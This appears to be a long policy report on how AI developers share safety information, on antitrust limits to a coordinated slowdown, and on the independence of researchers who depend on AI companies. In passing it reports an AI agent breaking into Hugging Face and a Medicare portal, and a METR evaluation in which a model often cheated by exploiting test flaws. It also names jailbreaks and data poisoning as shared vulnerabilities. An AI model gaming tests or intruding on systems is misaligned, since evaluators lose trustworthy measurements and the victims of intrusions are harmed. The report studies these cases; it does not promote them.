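This model predicts that large AI developers with interchangeable chatbots would share a good deal but withhold whatever would embarrass them most. It includes no data on how customers react. Keeping exchanges confidential makes leaks less likely, but customers may then never hear about the exchanges, which gives them less reason to feel reassured.

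### One exchange and many

Both models describe companies that choose once, whereas AI developers deal with one another for years. Suppose two developers each find a flaw every month that also affects the other. Reporting a flaw gives the recipient a benefit of 5 and the sender a loss of 2, in staff time and embarrassment. If both send reports, each gains 3. In a single exchange, a company avoids that loss of 2 by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, so neither sends a report.

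If the exchange continues and each company stops sending reports once the other stops, a company that keeps quiet gains 2 this month but loses 3 in every later month. If a company values a gain next month at δ times the same gain now, sharing indefinitely is worth 3/(1 − δ), while taking the other company's report once and then getting nothing is worth 5. Sharing therefore lasts if δ is at least 0.4.

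A company that expects to leave its rivals behind soon, or to run out of money, puts a lower value on future exchanges (a lower δ). Sharing is also harder to sustain when companies are slow to notice that a partner is withholding information. If noticing takes two months, δ must be at least 0.63, and if it takes four, about 0.8. Withholding is hard to detect in practice, because a company that sends nothing may have found nothing.

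If the group grows to six companies, each report helps five others, so a company receives reports worth 25 a month and still loses only 2 by sending its own. Sharing would last with δ as low as 0.08 if all the others stopped whenever one company went silent. But the other five probably wouldn't stop, because they would lose one another's reports to punish a single free-rider. A sharing group therefore needs a way to tell who contributes and to exclude those who don't.

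### What members of older schemes contribute

Companies outside AI have shared security information for decades, partly through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. These are non-profit bodies, usually one per industry, that collect reports from members, analyse them and send out warnings. A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged industries to set them up, and 19 technology companies announced theirs in January 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists reasons companies don't share, including legal risk, fear for their sales or share price, and competitors who take information without giving any. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told one of these centres.

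The best recent figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free computer feed of "indicators", such as internet addresses that attackers use, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started in 2016. Only 2 of its 188 participants contributed any indicators in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). Of 17 participants that gave the inspectors feedback, 11 said the indicators came with too little background to act on.

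The table combines those findings with figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million | Nine participants |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million | Not reported |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million | A federal participant that had supplied about 9 million had left |
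| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million | Mostly one company that joined in March |

The company that joined in 2024 supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed. It is a cybersecurity platform that passes on data from its own customers, so sharing each extra indicator probably takes almost no effort. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the companies that contribute are those that can share easily. The total number of indicators is also a poor measure of how well the scheme works, because a single participant can increase it tenfold or reduce it to almost nothing.

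Anyone eligible could join this feed and contribute nothing. A small industry group whose members know each other may do better, because they can put pressure on a member that never contributes. Still, the figures suggest that membership is not good evidence of sharing, though Wang and colleagues partly treated it that way when they scored the White House commitments.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

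The Forum's six members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It is voluntary and covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, or ways of "poisoning" a model by planting harmful examples in its training data.
- **Threats**, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

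The agreement also limits what recipients may do with a report. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they can use it to strengthen defences, design tests, prepare for incidents and do safety research, among other things. They can use it to generate training data only for safety purposes, such as fixing known gaps. These limits make it less risky to send a report, since a company that warns of a dangerous capability doesn't want to help its rivals build it. The limits are hard to enforce, however, because engineers can't forget that something is possible once they have learned it.

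Members exchange reports confidentially, through a system designed to protect their trade secrets and comply with competition law. Without confidentiality, a sharing body can quickly lose trust. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with the CERT Coordination Center in January 2003, claiming that the center had passed the company's vulnerability reports to third parties.

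In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate user or an attacker. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies and promised more updates over the coming months. The Forum's *Publications* page, whose latest entry dates from 31 July 2026, lists no later progress report.

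The Forum's statements include no numbers, and an outsider can't tell from them how many reports members exchanged, whether one company sent most of them, or whether anyone fixed a model as a result. The weaknesses of the government feed are public because Congress required inspectors to examine it every two years, whereas the Forum's statements are its own account of its work.

Information about capabilities has also been slow to reach governments. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told Congress that the newest models' hacking abilities followed a long-standing trend but still surprised some policymakers (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He wants companies and officials to strengthen the channels they already have. Companies' promises to share information leave a lot of room for judgment. Under Google's safety framework, the company would "aim to share" information with authorities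 if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety and sharing would help (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025).

### Model copying

The exchange of information on adversarial distillation, which became public in April 2026, is the clearest case of rivals helping each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to detect and block attempts to copy their models and to identify who is responsible. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

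All the conditions for sharing are present here. The attacker is an outsider, the victims have done nothing embarrassing, and a copier blocked by one company may turn to another. US officials reportedly estimate that American developers lose billions of dollars in profit a year to copying. But uncertainty about competition law has limited what the companies share.

Companies also have a safety reason to stop copying. Meserole points out that copying transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse a copy once its maker releases it openly. But the companies would have the same commercial reason to stop a copier that kept every safeguard, so their cooperation on copying doesn't show that they would share a warning that protected only the public.

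### Sharing tests, models and tools

Rivals can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. An exchange like this avoids the free-rider problem, because each company can see whether the other has done its part. But it revealed little about unreleased models, which companies most want to keep secret.

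In April 2026, Anthropic gave vetted organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, include Anthropic's competitors Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the principle that access should grow with trust and safeguards. Both programmes help defenders, but they also put a company's product in the hands of large customers, which makes sharing a model easier to justify to shareholders than sharing a list of its weaknesses.

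The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, shares tools, which members can do without revealing that they have been attacked. Its founders include Cisco, Cloudflare, Hugging Face and IBM, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), and it aims to give defenders open AI systems that they can control themselves. Sharing a tool costs its maker little once the tool exists, and wider use of open models benefits companies that sell the hardware and services to run them.

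TechInformed reports that OpenAI has asked the US government for a more ambitious, real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers would exchange threat information and coordinate urgent fixes. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had already called for an information-sharing centre for AI. Meserole would rather build on existing channels than create new institutions. That approach would also keep the Forum at the centre.

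The France-led declaration of November 2026 extends the idea to governments. Its signatories support "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, and a public collection of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format, Global News reports. The declaration isn't binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow up.

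Anthropic and OpenAI went further on 5 December 2026, when they jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement on recent advances in cryptography says they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The conditions for cooperation were unusually good. Neither company was to blame for the weaknesses, and neither could have kept them secret by staying silent, since the other had found some too.

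### Reports that hurt someone

Some warnings can seriously damage a competitor. On 11 June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Anthropic's Fable 5, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. At least five other companies contacted officials. The next day the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone until 1 July, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

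Amazon sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and the order affected none of them. But Amazon had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so the shutdown hurt Amazon too. Amazon's motives are unclear, and its researchers may simply have been alarmed. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could spot the same software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

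Whatever Amazon intended, the episode made it riskier for a company to admit to a jailbreak. A company that tells five rivals about a weakness in its own model now has to consider that one of them may report it to the government. A common severity scale, like the one Anthropic drafted with Amazon and others, could help by separating routine flaws from emergencies. The Forum proposed one in November 2026 (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

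Companies have the least to gain from reporting their own accidents. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and fought off the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its model as the attacker about a week later, SiliconANGLE reports. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

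OpenAI may have taken weeks to discover what its agent had done, so the delay doesn't prove that the company hid the breach. But the case shows a limit of voluntary exchange, because rivals can give each other warnings, while a health agency or a patient has nothing similar to offer in return. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement wouldn't have helped Australia, since only member companies receive the reports and the Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

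Companies are probably less willing to report jailbreaks than signs of an outside attack, but more willing to report them than their own accidents. A jailbreak that works on every model is easy to report because it doesn't embarrass any one company. If it works only on the sender's model, reporting it gives rivals little they can use and may give them an advantage in the market. Dangerous capabilities may be even harder to share, since a warning also reveals how far ahead the sender is.

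### Data that would settle it

The Forum could test this ranking without revealing any secrets. Each year it could publish, for each category:

- how many reports members sent, and how many of the six sent at least one;
- what share came from the largest contributor;
- the median number of days between finding a problem and reporting it;
- how many reports led a recipient to change a model or a safeguard.

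If members sent 300 reports about outside attackers, 40 about jailbreaks and two about dangerous capabilities, that would suggest that they share what harms them least, although outside attacks may also be more common. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by reading a random sample of each company's internal records and counting the problems the company found but never reported. After an accident, companies could publish the dates when it happened, when they discovered it and when they told the victim. In the Medicare case, those dates would show whether the delay came from slow detection or slow disclosure.

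An experiment could show whether sharing makes models safer. Suppose Forum members find 40 low-severity jailbreaks that work on a rival's model. The Forum immediately reports 20 of them, chosen at random, and holds back the rest for 30 days. On the last day, an outside evaluator tries all 40. If 6 of the reported jailbreaks still work, compared with 14 of the others, sharing has made a clear difference, though with so few cases the true effect could be between about 12 and 68 percentage points. If the two numbers are nearly equal, the rival is either ignoring the reports or finding the flaws without them.

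## Does competition law stop companies cooperating on safety?

US competition law allows most of what AI companies now do together on safety, but probably not the joint slowdown that several of their leaders endorsed in September 2026. In April 2026, after news that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against model copying, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, declined to discuss the case but said it was "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

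### What the law forbids

The main US competition (or "antitrust") statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. An informal understanding between rivals can count as an agreement. But a company that delays a model on its own doesn't violate this section, even if its competitors happen to do the same, because they haven't agreed to do it.

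Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". If competitors fix prices, cap output or divide up customers, a court won't ask whether the deal did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

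Companies that break competition law can face criminal fines of $100 million or more, and their executives can face up to ten years in prison, although prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only against clear-cut cartels. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

The Supreme Court largely ruled out safety as a defence under the rule of reason in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would push engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court didn't need to decide whether that was true. It held that Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule, so companies that think competition is dangerous in their industry have to ask Congress for an exception.

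Safety can still matter if a rule helps competition to work. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that limits on dentists' advertising might help patients, who can't easily judge a dentist's claims. The lower court therefore had to look more closely before condemning the limits. An AI company could use this reasoning to defend an agreement to publish test results in a common format, because customers can't easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one. An agreement to build less capable models would be much harder to defend.

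The European rule is similar in outline. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement is exempt if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had not fixed any prices, but they had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for that agreement. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others.

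### Four kinds of cooperation

The table gives grades under US law for four ways AI companies might cooperate. The grades are rough because a real case would depend on its details and no court has ruled on any of the four for AI.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping data on attacks and vulnerabilities | Low | Adding prices, customers or product plans |
| Running common safety tests | Low to moderate | Revealing what unreleased models can do, or when they will come out |
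| Setting a joint standard for releases | Moderate to high | Agreeing to hold back any model that fails, or shutting out rivals |
| Agreeing to slow development | High | Already close to a cap on output |

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and an attacker's methods reveal little about a company's prices or plans. Congress went further the following year with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts exchanges of threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. This exemption lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. It plainly covers signs of a hacker trying to steal model weights, but a jailbreak that gets biological weapons advice out of a chatbot may not count as a "cybersecurity threat".

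Companies can use common tests fairly safely if each decides for itself what to do about its results, but the legal risk grows as the tests reveal more about future products. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal briefing, treats discussions of model capabilities, release timing, training investment and deployment conditions as legally riskier than exchanges about particular flaws. This makes safety work harder because warnings about dangerous capabilities often reveal information about products too.

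A release standard can be lawful, and industries from electrical goods to aviation depend on standards, but a company can use one against a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the US fire-protection association to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's antitrust suit stand. An AI standard that only the largest developers could afford to meet would invite the same kind of suit, particularly if cloud providers refused to host models that failed it.

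An agreement to slow down AI development carries the most legal risk because it limits what competitors make. A court might hesitate to condemn it outright, since judges usually do that only with restraints they know well, and none has seen a pact on the speed of AI training. The companies would then get a full hearing under the rule of reason, but under National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, they couldn't win by proving that racing is dangerous.

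In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), a paper mainly about EU law, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield anticipated this conflict and asked which forms of cooperation recommended by AI safety researchers might be illegal. For example, OpenAI promises in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to building human-level AI first. Although a safety researcher might see this as a way to end a race, a competition lawyer would see two leading companies agreeing not to compete. Hua and Belfield thought companies could reduce much of the tension by designing their cooperation carefully. This is easier for the first two rows of the table than for the last.

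### The request for a waiver

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that, by the summer of 2026, senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The question attracted far more attention after 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises the essay's three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China. The second step created the legal problem. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust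 Debate* (Miller, 2026), the waiver would have covered few subjects, but one was joint limits on the pace of development. Such limits are the riskiest kind of cooperation in the table.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and welcomed federal safety requirements, but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. He was probably right about embedded evaluators, but his case is weaker if he meant agreed limits on development speed.

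Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, criticised the idea on 15 September, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from challengers. Lina Khan, FTC chair under President Biden, had already said that AI had no exemption from existing laws. Also on 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety.

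Stanley Woodward, who by then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. On 17 September he said that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier company with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

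The companies found little support in Washington. President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican Josh Hawley answered the companies' proposals with "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wanted to make developers liable when they recklessly design agents that cause harm. Liability would give each company its own reason to be careful, so the companies would have less need for agreements with one another.

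### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that this leaves subscribers with a worse product for their money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

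Small losses to each subscriber could add up to a large sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement delays an upgrade by three months, and the upgrade would have been worth an extra $2 a month to each of 10 million subscribers. Together they would have lost $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million.

The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. The complaint, as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, argues that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is very close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers in 1978. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation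 or even an exemption.

Proving an agreement will be harder. The complaint relies mostly on the public exchange of 12 September. It also traces the coordination back to July, when staff at the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But that statement asked the government to act, which the plaintiffs say they accept. Companies can also agree publicly that slower development would be better without agreeing to slow down. Rivals can collude through public announcements, but a court will usually want some evidence that each company's restraint depended on the others'.

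The companies' later conduct gives the plaintiffs mixed support. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November, which is hard to reconcile with a working cartel. But OpenAI had paused some training in September, and Anthropic postponed its next model. Each could say that it acted alone, though Lehane's weeks of private talks are an obvious place for the plaintiffs' lawyers to look for evidence of coordination.

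The latest rulings reported in the case are about procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on 27 October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration. In mid-November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The main question, whether there was an illegal agreement, is still undecided.

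### Whether the White House Accord helps

All four defendants signed the White House Accord eleven days after the suit began, but it gives them little protection. Only Congress can create an exemption from the Sherman Act, and a president can't do so by signing a voluntary text. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, oil companies accused of fixing prices pointed out that federal officials had known about their programme. The Court held that even tacit official approval would have been no defence.

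Being only "morally binding" does not protect the Accord from antitrust law either, because an unenforceable understanding between rivals can still break that law. It does make the Accord weak as a safety measure. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The Accord's legal risk is fairly low because each signatory checks its own models and hires its own auditor, and the text sets no limit on the pace of development. The promise to meet regularly and set standards carries more risk, because discussions could move from audit methods to release dates.

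### Collusion, or a law against restraint

People who oppose an exemption point out that slowing down can be profitable. If companies all agreed to postpone their next expensive training run, they could keep selling their current models at the same price. Newcomers and developers of open models, who might have used that time to catch up, would face rules that the leaders wrote. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, argues that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, and that genuine work on safety is already legal.

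Two car industry cases show why competition enforcers are wary when rivals cooperate for a good cause. In 1969 the big American car makers settled a Justice Department suit over a joint research programme on smog. The government had accused them of using it to delay pollution controls, which they did not admit. The European diesel case followed the same pattern half a century later. Both are good evidence that rivals can use cooperation on a public problem to avoid spending money on it. They are weaker evidence about an AI slowdown, because the car makers were accused of holding back safety technology, whereas Amodei wants to slow the development of the AI that needs it.

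Companies can reply that the law allows only the kind of restraint that works badly. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone reduced the risk of catastrophe far less than a rule binding all three. A company may lawfully slow down alone and lose customers as a result. If it agrees with its rivals to slow down together, which is closer to a binding rule, it may owe their customers triple damages. Antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and it has no good way to take account of a disaster that falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

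This is a strong argument for letting someone set a common pace, but not necessarily for letting the companies do it. They can legally ask Congress for a rule that binds everyone, so the two sides disagree mostly about whether there is time to wait for one. Amodei warned in his essay that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and Congress seldom legislates that fast. Someone who believes the warning has reason to accept a private agreement despite some risk of abuse, while someone who doubts it can wait for a law. The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, also says that AI "could kill us all", but he thinks private agreements between the companies make that more likely.

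### Ways around the problem

The easiest remedy is new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, modelled on the 2014 statement. It could list the kinds of safety information that companies may exchange. This guidance would only describe what the agencies intend to do. Judges may find it persuasive, but it can't stop private lawsuits like the one the subscribers filed the day after Woodward offered to talk.

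Companies planning to cooperate can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. They have to describe the plan in detail, and the letter covers only what they disclose. The request and the answer normally become public. This process would suit an evaluator's testing scheme well, but not an urgent response to a new danger, unless the department agreed to answer within days, as it did for medical supply projects early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

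A 1984 law, since extended, offers partial protection. Companies that register a joint research venture with the government are judged under the rule of reason, and if they lose, they generally pay only actual damages, not triple. Congress later gave similar protection to organisations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might therefore be better protected than its founders. But it would have to show that it makes decisions openly and gives different interests a fair say, which a body run by three companies might struggle to do. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, concludes that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

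A statutory exemption would protect companies best, because it could block private lawsuits as well as government ones. But it would also remove the main legal check on the people using it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". Congress could limit the danger to the public with an expiry date, a ban on discussing prices and a right for smaller developers to attend meetings, though each condition would make the exemption slower to use.

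The government could run safety talks between AI companies. The Korean War-era Defense Production Act already lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials have to supervise the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that no less restrictive approach would work. The president would also have to find a threat to national defence, and a president who called the danger a hoax may be unwilling to do that. A government that chairs the talks can also steer them, perhaps to favour companies it likes.

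By 30 November Amodei was asking for binding rules instead. In the sequel to his essay, he proposed a law that would let regulators block dangerous training runs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to build the next one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies that obey such a law don't need to agree with each other, so the antitrust problem mostly disappears. The proposal that Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day still has that problem. If companies agree among themselves not to train a model past some capability limit, they are agreeing to restrict what they make, however they measure capability.

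## Can researchers stay independent of the companies they study?

A company doesn't need its rivals' agreement to let outside researchers examine its models, so competition law rarely prevents this. But the researchers then depend on the company for access, and often for money or computing power too. They can keep much of their independence if someone else pays them and the company can't veto what they publish. As long as access is voluntary, though, a company that dislikes their findings can stop giving them access.

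### What each side offers

AI companies can offer researchers models, computing power, data on how people use AI, research funding and jobs. Academics offer scrutiny, credibility and trained students whom companies want to hire. A university team's finding that a model is safe persuades more people than the same claim from the company, because readers assume the company couldn't have changed the team's finding.

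Academics advance by publishing, but a company may want to keep their results from its competitors. They also work on different schedules, since a doctoral student may spend four years on one question and OpenAI can replace its leading model within three months. A company can also cut off a researcher's access after an unwelcome finding. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, interrupting research that it had reason to dislike. Facebook said the researchers had broken its rules on collecting data.

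The interests of researchers and AI companies overlap. A developer wants to hear about a dangerous flaw before criminals find it, and a researcher with early access can help. Conflict is more likely after the flaw is found, when someone has to decide who else to tell.

### How far ahead the companies are

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) documented in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* how quickly companies had overtaken universities. About 70% of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

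Later counts show the same trend. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 to industry, up from about 60% in 2023, although universities were still the largest source of highly cited research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that more than a third of papers on language AI published in 2024 had an industry author, compared with about 28% for 2000-2024 as a whole.

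Non-profit evaluators have also grown, but on a much smaller scale. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, less than it costs to train one leading model. OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR's founder, Barnes, points out that it also has to pay enough to attract people who might otherwise join the companies it evaluates.

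Researchers depend on the companies they investigate for access and computing. After the Hugging Face breach, three researchers from METR and another non-profit spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly running an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the breach. OpenAI paid for the computing, which would have cost about $400,000 at public prices, more than most university groups could afford.

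### Company money in universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) counted academics with financial ties to large technology companies. They listed 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They classified a professor as working on AI ethics if that professor had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

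| Professors | Total | Funding history known | Had direct company funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 (52% of those known) |
| AI | 135 | 83 | 48 (58%) |
| AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 (58%) |

In the paper, 32 of 33 AI ethics professors (97%) had some financial tie to the companies, counting any award, graduate fellowship, consultancy, job or internship at any point in their careers. The 33 exclude 16 professors who had published too little about themselves to classify. If none of those 16 had a tie, the share would fall to 65%. The true figure is probably between the two, since people are more likely to list an award they won than to state that they never had one.

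Professors who worked on AI ethics were no more likely to have direct company funding than AI professors in general, so the figures give little sign that companies were seeking out ethicists in particular. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, so their figures show how common financial ties to companies were but not whether those ties had any effect. They accept that they can't prove companies intended to influence anyone and that four elite universities don't represent all of academia.

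A comparison with the tobacco industry shows how money could distort a field even if every study is sound, by leaving the most important question unstudied. By 1986 the American tobacco companies' research council had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the lawyers who controlled the money rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

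The comparison with tobacco companies is limited because lawsuits exposed those companies' private motives, and no similar records exist for AI research. AI companies also pay for some research into the dangers of their own products, as the Frontier Model Forum did with its test of models' virology knowledge. They could still influence research in a milder way, by paying for work on weapons but not on whether they keep their promises.

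### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on how funding affects results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. The review pooled 75 studies of industry funding that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked (95% interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If half of independent trials reported that a treatment worked, for example, about 64% of sponsored trials would. The result for harms was too uncertain to show whether sponsored trials found fewer of them.

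Sponsored drug trials did about as well as others on most standard measures of design, so checking each trial for careless methods would have missed much of the bias. A sponsor can favor its own drug by comparing it with a weak alternative, reporting the most flattering outcome or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

Combining industry money with other funding may make research slightly more independent. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results favouring the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Some of this gap may not be due to bias, since companies fund trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work. The same caution applies to the Cochrane figures.

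### Whether the finding carries over to AI

One advantage AI research has over medicine is that a second team can often repeat a test on a public model in hours. A company would struggle to hide a result that any customer could reproduce. Unreleased models lack this protection because only the company and the outsiders it invites can use them.

AI evaluators also have more freedom in how they interpret results. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The model frequently cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust, but a less scrupulous evaluator could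 have published only the one that suited a sponsor, without falsifying anything.

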